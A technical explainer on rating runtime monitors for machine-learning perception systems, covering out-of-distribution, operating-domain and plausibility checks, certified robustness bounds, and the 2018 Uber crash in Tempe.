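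It is also unclear how much an input must change before it counts as unfamiliar. One of their networks classified 93.7 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80.4 percent after a moderate increase in brightness and to 37.9 percent after a large one. A monitor that rejected every moderately brightened photograph would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

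The illustrative table below shows how a good OOD detector can miss most errors. It covers 10,000 images, of which 200 are unfamiliar. The detector flags 95 percent of the unfamiliar images and 5 percent of the familiar ones.

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | 465 of 9,300 flagged | 25 of 500 flagged |
| Unfamiliar image | 95 of 100 flagged | 95 of 100 flagged |

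The detector flags 120 of the network's 600 errors, so its miss rate is 80 percent and its detection rating (D) on the radiotherapy scale is 10. Even a perfect OOD detector would flag only the 100 errors on unfamiliar images and miss the other 500.

Guerin and colleagues simulated such a perfect detector on 27 collections of unfamiliar pictures, using two networks for each. The detector typically still missed more than 7 percent of errors when the pictures showed objects outside the network's classes, and it missed a larger share when the pictures were corrupted or came from an attacker.

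The 7 percent probably understates the problem, because these tests contain far more unfamiliar pictures than most systems would receive. For the network that gets 6.3 percent of familiar pictures wrong, a perfect OOD detector would miss about 6 percent of the errors if half of all pictures showed unknown objects, but about 86 percent if only one picture in 100 did.

Guerin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the monitor that best detected unfamiliar pictures did not always best detect errors. Their argument matters less for a worksheet row about objects outside the network's classes, because any label the network gives such an object is wrong.

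### The landing experiment

Dario and colleagues used LARD, a collection of runway images generated with Google Earth Studio. They limited the ODD to a cone-shaped approach path, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and within 4 degrees of its centreline. They also limited the aircraft's descent angle, roll, pitch and yaw. Of the 12,212 training images, 7,868 met these conditions, and the team discarded the rest.

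They then split the remaining images by runway, because pictures of the same runway are too similar to use for both training and validation. The training set had 6,410 images of 22 runways, and the validation set had 1,458 images of five different runways. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 other runways, including some images taken outside the cone.

The detector was YOLOv5-n, a small network that can run in real time. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 70 percent of the total area the two covered. For example, a box 100 pixels wide passes if it is 10 pixels too far to one side (90/110, or 82 percent) but fails at 20 pixels (80/120, or 67 percent). The team counted the whole image as wrong if the network missed the runway or drew a false box.

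They built a simple monitor of each kind:

- The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's recorded position and attitude with the limits of the cone. The written ODD also required clear daylight, but the monitor couldn't check this because the data set has no weather records.
- The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a stand-in for contrast) and number of edges. The team fitted a curve to the training values of each property and cut off the extremes, for example at 1 percent. An image with any property beyond its cut-off was rejected.
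- The OMS monitor used the numbers in the network's last layer before its output. The team collected these numbers for correct detections, sorted them into groups and recorded the range that each group covered. At runtime, the monitor rejected a detection that fell outside all of these ranges.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

The team scored the monitors with the simplest version of the three measures from Guerin and colleagues. In that version, each measure is a share of all images. Safety gain is the share the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects, residual hazard is the share the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts, and availability cost is the share the network gets right and the monitor rejects. The miss rate is residual hazard divided by the network's error rate.

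| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Miss rate | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 77% | 20.5% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 80% | 19.1% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 80% | 10.6% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 63% | 34.9% |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 63% | 27.7% |
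| OOD and OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 65% | 27.3% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 52% | 40.8% |

Every combination gets a D of 10, and two of the monitors hardly did better than chance. The network got about 447 images wrong. The ODD monitor caught about 102 of these, while rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 92. The OOD monitor caught about 91, compared with 85 at random. Only the OMS monitor was clearly useful, catching 88 errors when random rejection would have caught 47.

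Dario and colleagues say that the gains from combined monitors nearly match the sum of the individual gains, and cite this as evidence that the monitors complement each other. But the three individual gains add up to 0.127, and the combined gain was 0.097. Monitors that rejected images at random would also complement each other, because they would mostly reject different images. With all three monitors running, the network was still wrong on 17.7 percent of accepted images, compared with 20.2 percent of all images without a monitor.

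The calculation also assumes that rejecting an image is always safe, but a rejection could make an aircraft abandon a landing, which carries some risk. If an unnecessary rejection were more than about 31 percent as dangerous as an undetected error (0.097/0.311), the three monitors together would make the landing less safe.

### Noise, blur and fog

In a second experiment, the team corrupted the test images in five ways at three levels each and reran the OOD and OMS monitors. The ODD monitor can't detect these corruptions because the aircraft's position and attitude stay the same. The table shows selected results, converted to miss rates.

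| Corruption | Images the network gets wrong | OOD miss rate | OOD images rejected | OMS miss rate | OMS images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 32% | 0% | 99.8% | 88% | 15% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 0% | 100% | 94% | 13% |
| Light fog | 24% | 63% | 40% | 79% | 13% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 4% | 95% | 73% | 17% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 85% | 19% | 84% | 17% |

The OOD monitor caught every error under noise because it rejected nearly every image. That is reasonable under heavy noise, when the network is usually wrong, but under light noise the network is right about two-thirds of the time, so the monitor discards about two good images for each bad one. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruption is rare.

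Frosted blur is more worrying, because the monitor accepted most of the images while the network's error rate nearly doubled. The OMS monitor, the best of the three on clean images, did worse than chance under noise. When the noise was heavy, it rejected 13 percent of images but caught only 6 percent of errors. Dario and colleagues suggest that corruption disturbs the network's internal features, which the OMS monitor depends on, so they recommend running an OOD monitor first.

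They conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use, and call for better ways of choosing test data. They tested only on synthetic images, so the results may not hold for images from real cameras.

### A second measurement, on city streets

Salvi, Weiss and Trapp used the same three measures in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*. Their monitor uses weather, time of day, road type and image quality to predict whether an object detector will miss something. It groups similar conditions and learns a readable rule for each group. For example, it learned that the detector was unreliable on some dark city streets in clear weather. The researchers excluded two unreliable groups from the ODD and tested the monitor on the remaining driving images.

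| Errors counted | Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any missed object | Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 |
| Any missed object | Random | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 |
| Missed car stopped ahead | Fuzzy rules | 0 | 0.005 | 0.032 |
| Missed car stopped ahead | Neural network | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.769 |

The fuzzy monitor missed 96 percent of all errors and all of the dangerous ones, so it gets a D of 10 for both. Salvi and colleagues point out that it reduces availability only slightly and argue that little safety was left to gain inside the ODD. The test did have only about 11 dangerous misses, but a monitor that catches none of them deserves no credit for detection. The neural network monitor caught about 85 percent of the dangerous misses but rejected more than three-quarters of the images.

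The comparison is only approximate, because safety gain and residual hazard add up to 0.414 for the fuzzy monitor and 0.396 for the random one, when the totals should be equal.

Counting single images can also overstate the danger. In the driving example, the tracking software loses a car only after nine consecutive misses, and a crash requires five more misses. A team rating a monitor for this hazard should therefore count the sequences of misses that the monitor fails to interrupt in time.

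### An ODD monitor in flight

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, describe a flight test at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). A drone stood in for an air taxi, and mannequins stood in for the people its network looked for on the landing site. The operational design domain (ODD) required the drone to stay inside a set area, fly at an altitude of 20 to 50 metres and a speed of at most 10 metres a second, and keep its camera within 10 degrees of vertical.

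The team made 12 flights and deliberately broke at least one of these limits on six of them, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They labelled 587 randomly chosen images. Across all flights, the network found 51 percent of the mannequins, and 74 percent of its detections were correct. Inside the ODD, these figures were 87 and 96 percent.

Torens and colleagues don't report how many images fell outside the ODD, but their figures still put an upper bound on the monitor's miss rate. The network found about 349 of the 684 mannequins in the images and missed 335. Even if all 349 were inside the ODD, the network can have missed only about 52 there. The monitor would therefore have flagged at least 283 of the 335 misses, which gives a miss rate of at most 16 percent and a D of 9 or better.

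This is much better than the runway result, probably because the drone flew so far outside its limits. On the runway images, the network was wrong about 22 percent of the time outside the cone and 20 percent inside, so checking the cone did little to identify errors.

The drone's rating also depends on the flight plan. Suppose an air taxi encounters 950 people inside its ODD and 50 outside, and misses 13 percent of the first group and 85 percent of the second. It misses about 166 people in total, and the ODD monitor flags only about 42 of those cases. The monitor's miss rate rises to about 74 percent and D rises to 10, although neither the monitor nor the network has changed.

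For the last flight, the team put three layers of clear tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. The share of edges was at most 0.01 in these images and at least 0.1 in the others, so a threshold could separate all of them. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly differed between the two groups. The edge measure works for this one severe kind of blur, but the runway results under frosted blur suggest that milder kinds can go undetected. The drone's monitors were not yet connected to its autopilot, so the test couldn't show whether a warning would have stopped a landing in time.

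### What to enter in the worksheet

In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues advise testing a monitor against every threat that the safety analysis identifies, because it may catch errors better under some threats than others. The runway detector therefore needs at least four rows.

| Cause of the runway error | Monitor to credit | Evidence | D |
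|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft outside the approach cone | ODD | Failure rates of the position and attitude sensors | Depends on the sensors |
| Heavy noise | OOD | No errors missed on 79 runways | 6 |
| Light frosted blur | OOD | 81% of errors missed | 10 |
| None visible: clean image, aircraft inside the cone | OMS | About 80% missed on the mixed test set | 10 |

The ODD monitor could receive the best rating, but only in its own row, and it should get no credit for errors inside the cone. It compares sensor readings with fixed limits, so engineers can verify its rules and calculate its diagnostic coverage as they would for other hardware.

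The rating of 6 for heavy noise is cautious because images of the same runway are alike. The test contained about 1,800 errors, which would support a 2 if they were independent, but having no misses across 79 runways shows only that the miss rate is probably below 5 percent. The worksheet should also record that the monitor caught every error by rejecting every image, so the aircraft needs another way to land.

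The OMS monitor is worth running even with a D of 10, since it caught a fifth of the errors while rejecting about 8 percent of the good images. It would have to catch at least four times as many errors to get a 9 in the last row.

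## Hostile inputs: measured detection rates and proven bounds

The runway team chose its noise, blur and fog without regard to the monitors. An attacker can instead study the monitor and look for an input it misses. A miss rate measured on ordinary inputs is an average over those inputs, so it doesn't measure how well the monitor catches inputs chosen by an attacker. Suppose a monitor flags 950 of 1,000 unfamiliar objects. Its miss rate is 5 percent, which gives a D of 6 on the radiotherapy scale. An attacker who finds one of the 50 objects it misses can use that object every time, which raises the miss rate on the attacker's inputs to 100 percent.

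An attacker may be able to make a network or its monitor fail by altering an input instead of using a different object. Such an input is called an adversarial example, and the change is often too slight for people to notice. Several detectors looked strong in their first evaluations but later failed against attacks adapted to them. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) showed this for two published defences.

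### What an evaluation has to state

A claim about attacks means little without a threat model, which Mercolli and colleagues describe as a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. If a team sets no limits, it has to assume that any change is possible, and then it can't say anything about robustness. For a horse on the road, a threat model might read:

- Goal: make the monitor accept a picture of the horse.
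- Knowledge: the attacker has copies of the network and the monitor.
- Capability: the attacker can change each colour value in the picture by up to 1 percent of its full range.

An attacker could also make the monitor flag ordinary pictures, which would make it easy to stop a car that brakes at every alarm. Mercolli and colleagues note that adversarial examples made for one model often work on others, so keeping the network secret gives only limited protection. They want vendors of medical software to document their threat model and robustness tests, even if the code stays secret.

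The evaluation should also report the detection threshold, the miss rates with and without an attack, and whether the attack targeted the complete detector. Even with these details, a failed attack proves little, because a better attack may exist.

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) tests a detector that scores 25 noisy copies of each picture and takes the median. The detector also uses how much the scores vary, because scores for unfamiliar pictures tend to be less stable. Attacks could change pictures by up to about 3 percent of the colour range. With one of the two error rates held at 5 percent, the other on CIFAR-10 was 99.99 percent for the plain softmax score and 82 percent for the best version of the detector. If 82 percent is the miss rate, D is 10. If it is the false-alarm rate, the monitor flags four in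 five ordinary pictures. The attacks targeted the underlying score, so an attack on the complete detector might be more effective.

### How to bound the confidence around a picture

A team can try to prove that no harmful change exists within a small region, instead of searching for one. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) did this in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* by calculating an upper limit on a network's confidence for any picture in the region.

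Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the network with a range. Suppose two colour values are 0.60 and 0.30, and each can change by up to 0.01 either way. If the next layer calculates 2x₁ − 3x₂, the ordinary result is 0.30. The highest possible result is 2 × 0.61 − 3 × 0.29 = 0.35, and the lowest is 2 × 0.59 − 3 × 0.31 = 0.25. The software passes the range from 0.25 to 0.35 to the next layer and repeats the calculation until it reaches the logits.

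It then limits how far each class's logit can exceed the others. If the gap between class k and class l is at most uₖₗ, then

confidence in class k ≤ 1 / (1 + sum over the other classes l of exp(−uₖₗ))

For example, if the pedestrian score can exceed the bicycle score by at most 0.5 and the car score by at most 0.8, the confidence in pedestrian is at most 1 / (1 + 0.61 + 0.45), or 49 percent. If the confidence limits for bicycle and car are also below 70 percent, a monitor that flags everything under 70 percent will flag every picture in the region.

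The limit is safe but can be far too high, because the calculation assumes every value can reach its worst extreme at once, and the ranges can widen from layer to layer. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore trained the network to keep the limit low. They used outlier exposure, but penalised the highest possible confidence in the region around an outlier instead of the confidence on the outlier itself. One of their CIFAR-10 networks, which has no class for apes, provably has less than 22.7 percent confidence in any class for one chimpanzee picture, even if every colour value changes by up to 1 percent. With ten classes, confidence in the top class can't be lower than 10 percent.

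### Guaranteed and ordinary detection

Both groups report a guaranteed AUROC, which compares the confidence on a familiar image with the highest possible confidence around an unfamiliar one. An ordinary network scores zero because nobody has a useful upper limit on its confidence around unfamiliar images.

| Method | Familiar and unfamiliar pictures | Largest change per value | Accuracy | Ordinary AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
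|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | House numbers and CIFAR-10 | 3% | 96.3% | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| Same | Handwritten digits and letters | 30% | 98.7% | 0.990 | 0.033 |
| Same | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 1% | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.423 |
| Meinke and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 1% | 95.0% | 0.898 | 0.461 |
| Same | Animals and flowers | 1% | 97.3% | 0.969 | 0.575 |

The guarantee is nearly perfect for house numbers, which look nothing like animals and vehicles. There is almost no guarantee for letters, although the ordinary AUROC is 0.99 and the network was not trained on any letters. However, the permitted change for letters is very large.

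Bitterwolf and colleagues' network misclassifies about 10 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 5 percent for the ordinary network that Meinke and colleagues trained. This is partly because Bitterwolf and colleagues' method needs a fairly shallow network, since the ranges become too wide in deep ones. In worksheet terms, the team would get the guarantee but also more frequent errors.

Meinke and colleagues avoid this loss by using two networks. A small one estimates the probability p that a picture is familiar, and an ordinary classifier of any design labels it. With K classes, the combined output for each class is

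p × (classifier's probability) + (1 − p) / K

The classifier's probability can't exceed 1, so the combined confidence can't exceed p + (1 − p) / K, and only the small network needs a proven limit. The small network's design also pushes p towards zero in almost every direction as inputs move far from the training data, which removes the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks.

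The miss rates look much worse. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) later added a network that removes noise from the picture before it reaches the classifier. All the thresholds below accept 95 percent of familiar pictures, and an attacker can change each colour value by up to 1 percent.

| Detector | Unfamiliar pictures | Ordinary miss rate | Miss rate under attack | Guaranteed limit |
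|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meinke and colleagues | House numbers | 9.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Same | CIFAR-100 | 48.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Same, small network alone | Aircraft | 51.0% | 66.5% | 67.8% |
| Franco and colleagues | Average of several collections | 5.3% | 34.6% | 100% |

The true worst case lies between the last two columns. For Franco and colleagues' detector, it could be anywhere from 35 to 100 percent, but D is 10 throughout that range. For the other detector, the two columns are almost equal, so a better proof could hardly tighten the bound. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods they tested could give useful bounds on this rate.

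A detector can have a guaranteed AUROC of about 0.5 even when the guaranteed upper bound on its miss rate is 100 percent, because the miss rate depends on the threshold. Suppose p is at most 0.6 around an unfamiliar picture. With ten classes, the confidence is then at most 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64. A familiar picture with a confidence of 0.9 still ranks higher, which raises the guaranteed AUROC. But if the threshold has to be 0.5 to accept 95 percent of familiar pictures, the unfamiliar picture could still score above it, so an alarm isn't guaranteed.

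Teams should check that the three rates in the table never fall from left to right. In another comparison, Franco and colleagues list an older method with an ordinary miss rate of 8.7 percent, a miss rate under attack of 51.6 percent and a guaranteed upper limit of zero. That limit must be wrong, because the rates measured in tests exceed it.

### Why a bound covers only the changes it names

The limits above apply when no colour value changes by more than a fixed amount, which is called an ℓ∞ limit. An ℓ2 limit instead restricts the overall change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A change can meet one limit and exceed the other. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 0.01 gives an ℓ2 change of 0.01 × √3,072, or 0.55. Changing one value by 0.3 gives an ℓ2 change of only 0.3, but it is 30 times the ℓ∞ limit of 0.01.

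Franco and colleagues also derive an ℓ2 guarantee by averaging a network's output over 10,000 noisy copies of each picture, which makes the output change slowly as the picture changes. With the noise they used, the guarantee covers an ℓ2 change of about 0.38 at best, which includes the single altered value but not the small change to all 3,072. The guaranteed miss rate is 68 percent, still a D of 10. That rate understates the problem, because the method sets the confidence to zero when it can't establish a limit for a picture, so an unfamiliar picture without any guarantee counts as caught. The guarantee also applies only to the averaged output, and at 5 milliseconds a run, a car would need 50 seconds to complete the 10,000 runs for one picture.

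*Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) reports a guaranteed AUROC of 0.982 on one set of product images for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.2. Stronger noise would extend the guarantee to larger changes, but the paper warns that it could also cover the defects.

Other limits on scope are easier to overlook:

- The bounds from Bitterwolf, Meinke and their colleagues cover altered pictures of unfamiliar objects. They don't cover an altered picture of a bicycle that the network then labels as a pedestrian.
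- A guaranteed miss rate allows for the worst change to each picture, but it is still an average over the original pictures. An attacker can choose the original too.
- A bound on false alarms isn't a bound on misses. In a stress test in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the false-alarm rate stayed at about 5 percent, as certified, while the share of unfamiliar inputs detected fell from 61.5 to 0.4 percent.
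- Cheaper certificates may hold only on average, like the conformal guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) limits how often a fast check wrongly approves an input as robust, but the rate for a single class, such as bicycles, can be much higher.

These bounds cover a change to the scene itself, such as paint on the road, only if the resulting image stays within the permitted region.

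### Attacks in the worksheet

One way to handle attacks is to leave them to a separate security analysis, because FMEA scores faults. Its occurrence and detection ratings assume that the cause of a failure doesn't adapt to the controls, whereas an attacker does. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* lends this view some support by treating adversarial inputs as a separate threat that is likely to fool general-purpose monitors and needs dedicated ones.

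On this view, the row for unfamiliar objects keeps its ordinary rating, and attacks get no D rating. Franco and colleagues' detector would get a 7 for its miss rate of 5.3 percent, with a note that the rating assumes nobody is interfering. The note is essential because a security team that saw only the 7 might count the detector as protection against attackers.

Mercolli and colleagues, by contrast, argue that adversarial examples are useful worst-case tests even where nobody expects an attack. They trained a network to outline the liver on CT scans. It did well on its test set, but a barely visible change to one scan clearly spoiled the outline, a weakness that could not be seen in the ordinary test score. The O of 3 for the non-robust model in their worksheet is based on the assumption that nobody crafts inputs. A vendor whose threat model fits the clinic's task and covers many kinds of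 failure could justify a lower O and possibly a lower D.

Worst-case testing supports a D of 10 for every detector in the table of miss rates. Bitterwolf and colleagues' result on house numbers might support a lower D, but only after a team has fixed a threshold and calculated the guaranteed miss rate. If that rate were 10 percent, D would be 7 for the named changes and still 10 for all others.

A 10 from such a test shouldn't replace the ordinary rating, because random sensor noise will rarely produce the one change that does the most harm. It is better to add a separate row for small changes to the input, with its own O and D. With S = 8, O = 3 and D = 10, the car industry's table gives that row medium priority. If the team expects an attacker who can repeat a successful input, O rises to 8 or more, and the priority becomes high even if the monitor has a proven bound.

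## The 2018 Tempe crash: plausibility and consistency checks

Perception systems can also fail without an attacker. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept changing how it classified her. Engineers can look for such errors without a confidence score by checking whether an output is physically possible (a plausibility check) or whether outputs agree with one another or with a second source (a consistency check).

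### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour, or 20 metres a second. Radar supplied the first class in the timeline, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, supplied the rest.

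| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between the two | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
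| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency, suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans to slow gradually |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, so it treated them as stationary. Judging by the lane widths, Herzberg was crossing at about 1.6 metres a second, a normal walking pace. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing where there was no crosswalk.

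The software first considered emergency braking 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and allowed it to increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision required exceeding these limits, the software suppressed braking for one second, because Uber was worried about false alarms. The operator got no alert when this pause began. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within the limits. It could not, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

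Uber relied on the operator as the last detection control. She was looking down towards her phone until about one second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react. Uber already had evidence that operators were an unreliable control, since its infrequent video checks had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018.

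### What a check on the labels would have needed

A real object doesn't turn from a vehicle into a bicycle, so the changing labels were a sign of error. Suppose a continuity rule flags any object whose class changes three times within two seconds. The lidar label first changed 4.2 seconds before impact, and at least two more changes followed between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. The rule would have flagged the object at least 2.7 seconds before impact.

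A label-consistency check works only if it links the labels to one object. Uber's software treated Herzberg as a new object each time it changed her classification, so a check that used the software's own tracks would have found several short-lived objects, each with one consistent label. The check needs a separate record of positions that continues when the classification changes. With that record, it could also have compared each predicted path with where she went next.

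The alarm would also have had to make the car brake. Under Uber's limits, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, and stopping from 20 metres a second takes about 42 metres. An alarm 2.7 seconds before impact would have left about 52 metres, so the car would have had to start braking within half a second. If it had started later, the software would have treated the situation as an emergency, and the car would have travelled another 20 metres during the pause. If the alarm had only alerted the operator, the outcome would have depended on how quickly a distracted operator looked up.

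These figures leave out computer and brake delays and assume that the car would brake for an object it expected to stay out of its way. One crash can't show how often labels flicker on bushes, signs and parked cars, and a car that brakes hard for each of them could cause other crashes. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, so running the rule on recordings from such trips could have provided a false-alarm rate. Without that rate, nobody can say whether Uber could have used the rule, let alone whether it would have saved Herzberg.

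Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Uber also removed the one-second pause and allowed for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software labelled Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. The simulation included these and other changes, so it doesn't show how much keeping earlier positions contributed.

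### Five kinds of rule

The table gives an example of each main kind of check and applies it to Herzberg's case.

| Check | Example of a rule | Result in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | A pedestrian moves at no more than 13 metres a second | No alarm, she was walking |
| Continuity over time | A class changes at most twice in two seconds | Alarm |
| Agreement with a map | A vehicle in a lane moves along it | Alarm, if the check keeps her positions |
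| Agreement between sensors | Every lidar object matches a camera object | Possibly an early alarm |
| Agreement between outputs of one network | Three vehicle boxes never overlap heavily | Not known |

The speed limit in the first row is slightly above the fastest human sprint. To apply it, the check needs two detections of the same object and an allowance for errors in position:

lowest possible speed = (distance between detections − 2 × position error) / time between them

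Suppose a network estimates that a pedestrian is 20.0 metres ahead and 3.0 metres to the left. A tenth of a second later, after correction for the car's movement, it estimates that the same pedestrian is 18.8 metres ahead and 4.6 metres to the left. The two points are √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2.0 metres apart, which implies a speed of 20 metres a second. If each position could be wrong by 0.3 metres, the pedestrian moved at least 1.4 metres, at a speed of at least 14 metres a second. This is still over the limit, so the check raises an alarm.

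If the detections were only 1.5 metres apart, the lowest possible speed would be 9 metres a second and the pair would pass. At this frame rate, the rule catches only jumps of more than 1.9 metres. Comparing positions one second apart reduces the effect of the position error but delays the alarm.

Engineers can set such limits by hand or estimate them from data. Salay and colleagues, for example, set a nine-foot limit on a pedestrian's height. In *Finding Label and Model Errors*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues learn from data how common each value is, so that 30 miles an hour counts as a normal speed for a car and 300 does not.

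Plausibility rules based on maps can rest on the false assumption that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks. Uber's software already compared kerbs, signs and buildings with a stored map to confirm the car's position, which is sensible because they don't move. But a rule that treats a pedestrian as implausible wherever the map shows no crosswalk would have rejected the correct label for Herzberg. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks.

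The result for sensor agreement is uncertain because the timeline doesn't include separate camera detections. In the forward camera's recording, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, while lidar had registered an object more than three seconds earlier. A rule that required both sensors to agree might have raised an early alarm, but it might also have raised one for every dimly lit object that night.

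### How many alarms are real

In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) tested rules of this kind, which they call model assertions, on finished networks. Each assertion is a short program that reads a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious the apparent error is. None of the six they tested took more than 60 lines of code. For each one, they drew 50 random cases that had triggered it and checked by hand whether the model was wrong.

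| Rule raises an alarm when | Alarms that were real errors |
|---|---|
| A face in a television scene changes identity, gender or hair colour | 100% |
| A heart-rhythm label changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 100% |
| A vehicle vanishes from a video and soon returns | 96% |
| A vehicle appears in a video only briefly | 88% |
| Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
| Lidar and camera detections of vehicles don't match | 98% |

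These are good results, although with 50 real alarms out of 50, up to about 6 percent of the rule's alarms could still be false at 95 percent confidence. They don't give a detection rating, because nobody counted the errors that triggered no alarm. Suppose a network gets 500 of 10,000 frames wrong and a rule flags 50 frames, 48 of them real errors. Then 96 percent of the rule's alarms are real and its false-alarm rate is only 0.02 percent, but it misses 90 percent of the errors and gets a D of 10.

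The strongest argument for model assertions is that they can catch confident errors. Kang and colleagues used them on street video to find errors with higher confidence than about 94 percent of all the boxes the network drew. A confidence threshold would flag those errors last, so the two kinds of monitor should complement each other. However, they plotted only the ten most confident errors that each assertion caught, which shows that such catches happen but not how often.

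Assertions can also improve the occurrence rating by making errors rarer. Kang and colleagues used three of the rules to correct training labels automatically, for example by filling in a vehicle that had vanished for one frame. On the street video, this raised the detector's average precision score from 34.4 to 49.9.

The rules require a high frame rate. One of the driving data sets had only two frames a second, too few for the rule about vanishing vehicles, because a car travelling at 20 metres a second moves 10 metres between frames.

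The one published figure for missed errors comes from a different task. Databricks (2022) reports in slides that the learned method found 75 percent of the errors in human labels for one driving scene, measured against an expert's exhaustive search. A miss rate of 25 percent would be a D of 10 on the radiotherapy scale. The slides also show overlapping but unlikely tracks that hand-written assertions had missed. These results all come from recorded data, so they can't show whether an alarm would come in time on the road.

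### Comparing a camera with lidar

Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, describe a complete check between two sensors. One network lists the objects in the camera picture, and another lists those in the lidar data. The monitor then works in four steps:

1. It calculates a safety zone around the car from its speed, steering angle and braking ability.
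2. It removes every object outside the zone from both lists.
3. It compares each remaining camera object with each lidar object by class, distance, width and height, and pairs them if the differences are below set thresholds.
4. It reports an inconsistency if an object still has no partner after a time limit.

The time limit allows for sensors that update at different rates, but it delays the alarm, and this delay counts towards the fault-handling time.

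The test used a stationary model car and three scenes. When a wooden dummy stood inside the zone and only the lidar camera detected it, the monitor reported an inconsistency. It correctly reported none when the dummy stood outside the zone, or when both sensors detected a traffic light inside it. Three scenes can show that the program runs as intended, but they are too few to estimate a miss rate or a false-alarm rate. Aslam and colleagues left moving objects and the car's reaction to an alarm for later work.

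The direction of the comparison also matters. A short example program by Kang and colleagues counts lidar objects that have no match in the camera image, but not camera objects that lidar missed. The two-list method checks for both.

### Errors that pass every check

Suppose a network labels a cyclist as a pedestrian in every frame for three seconds. The cyclist is 1.8 metres tall and moves at 4 metres a second, a believable speed for a jogger. The label never changes, the map shows a road, and lidar detects an object there. None of these checks raises an alarm unless the lidar system also classifies the object correctly. This is the mislabelled bicycle from the first worksheet, and its D stays at 10.

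Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, argue that lasting errors are the main danger in a well-designed system, because a single wrong output shouldn't be enough to cause harm. They propose checking recent outputs for swings back and forth, but had no results for this part yet. The check would suit a case like Herzberg's, but it would miss a network that is wrong in the same way for three seconds, which is also a lasting error.

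On 11,000 pictures of welds, simple checks for dark, bright or blurred images caught 90 to 100 percent of the badly degraded ones, and 68 to 79 percent of the alarms were real. These figures measure how well the checks detect degraded pictures, not network errors, so they don't give a D rating.

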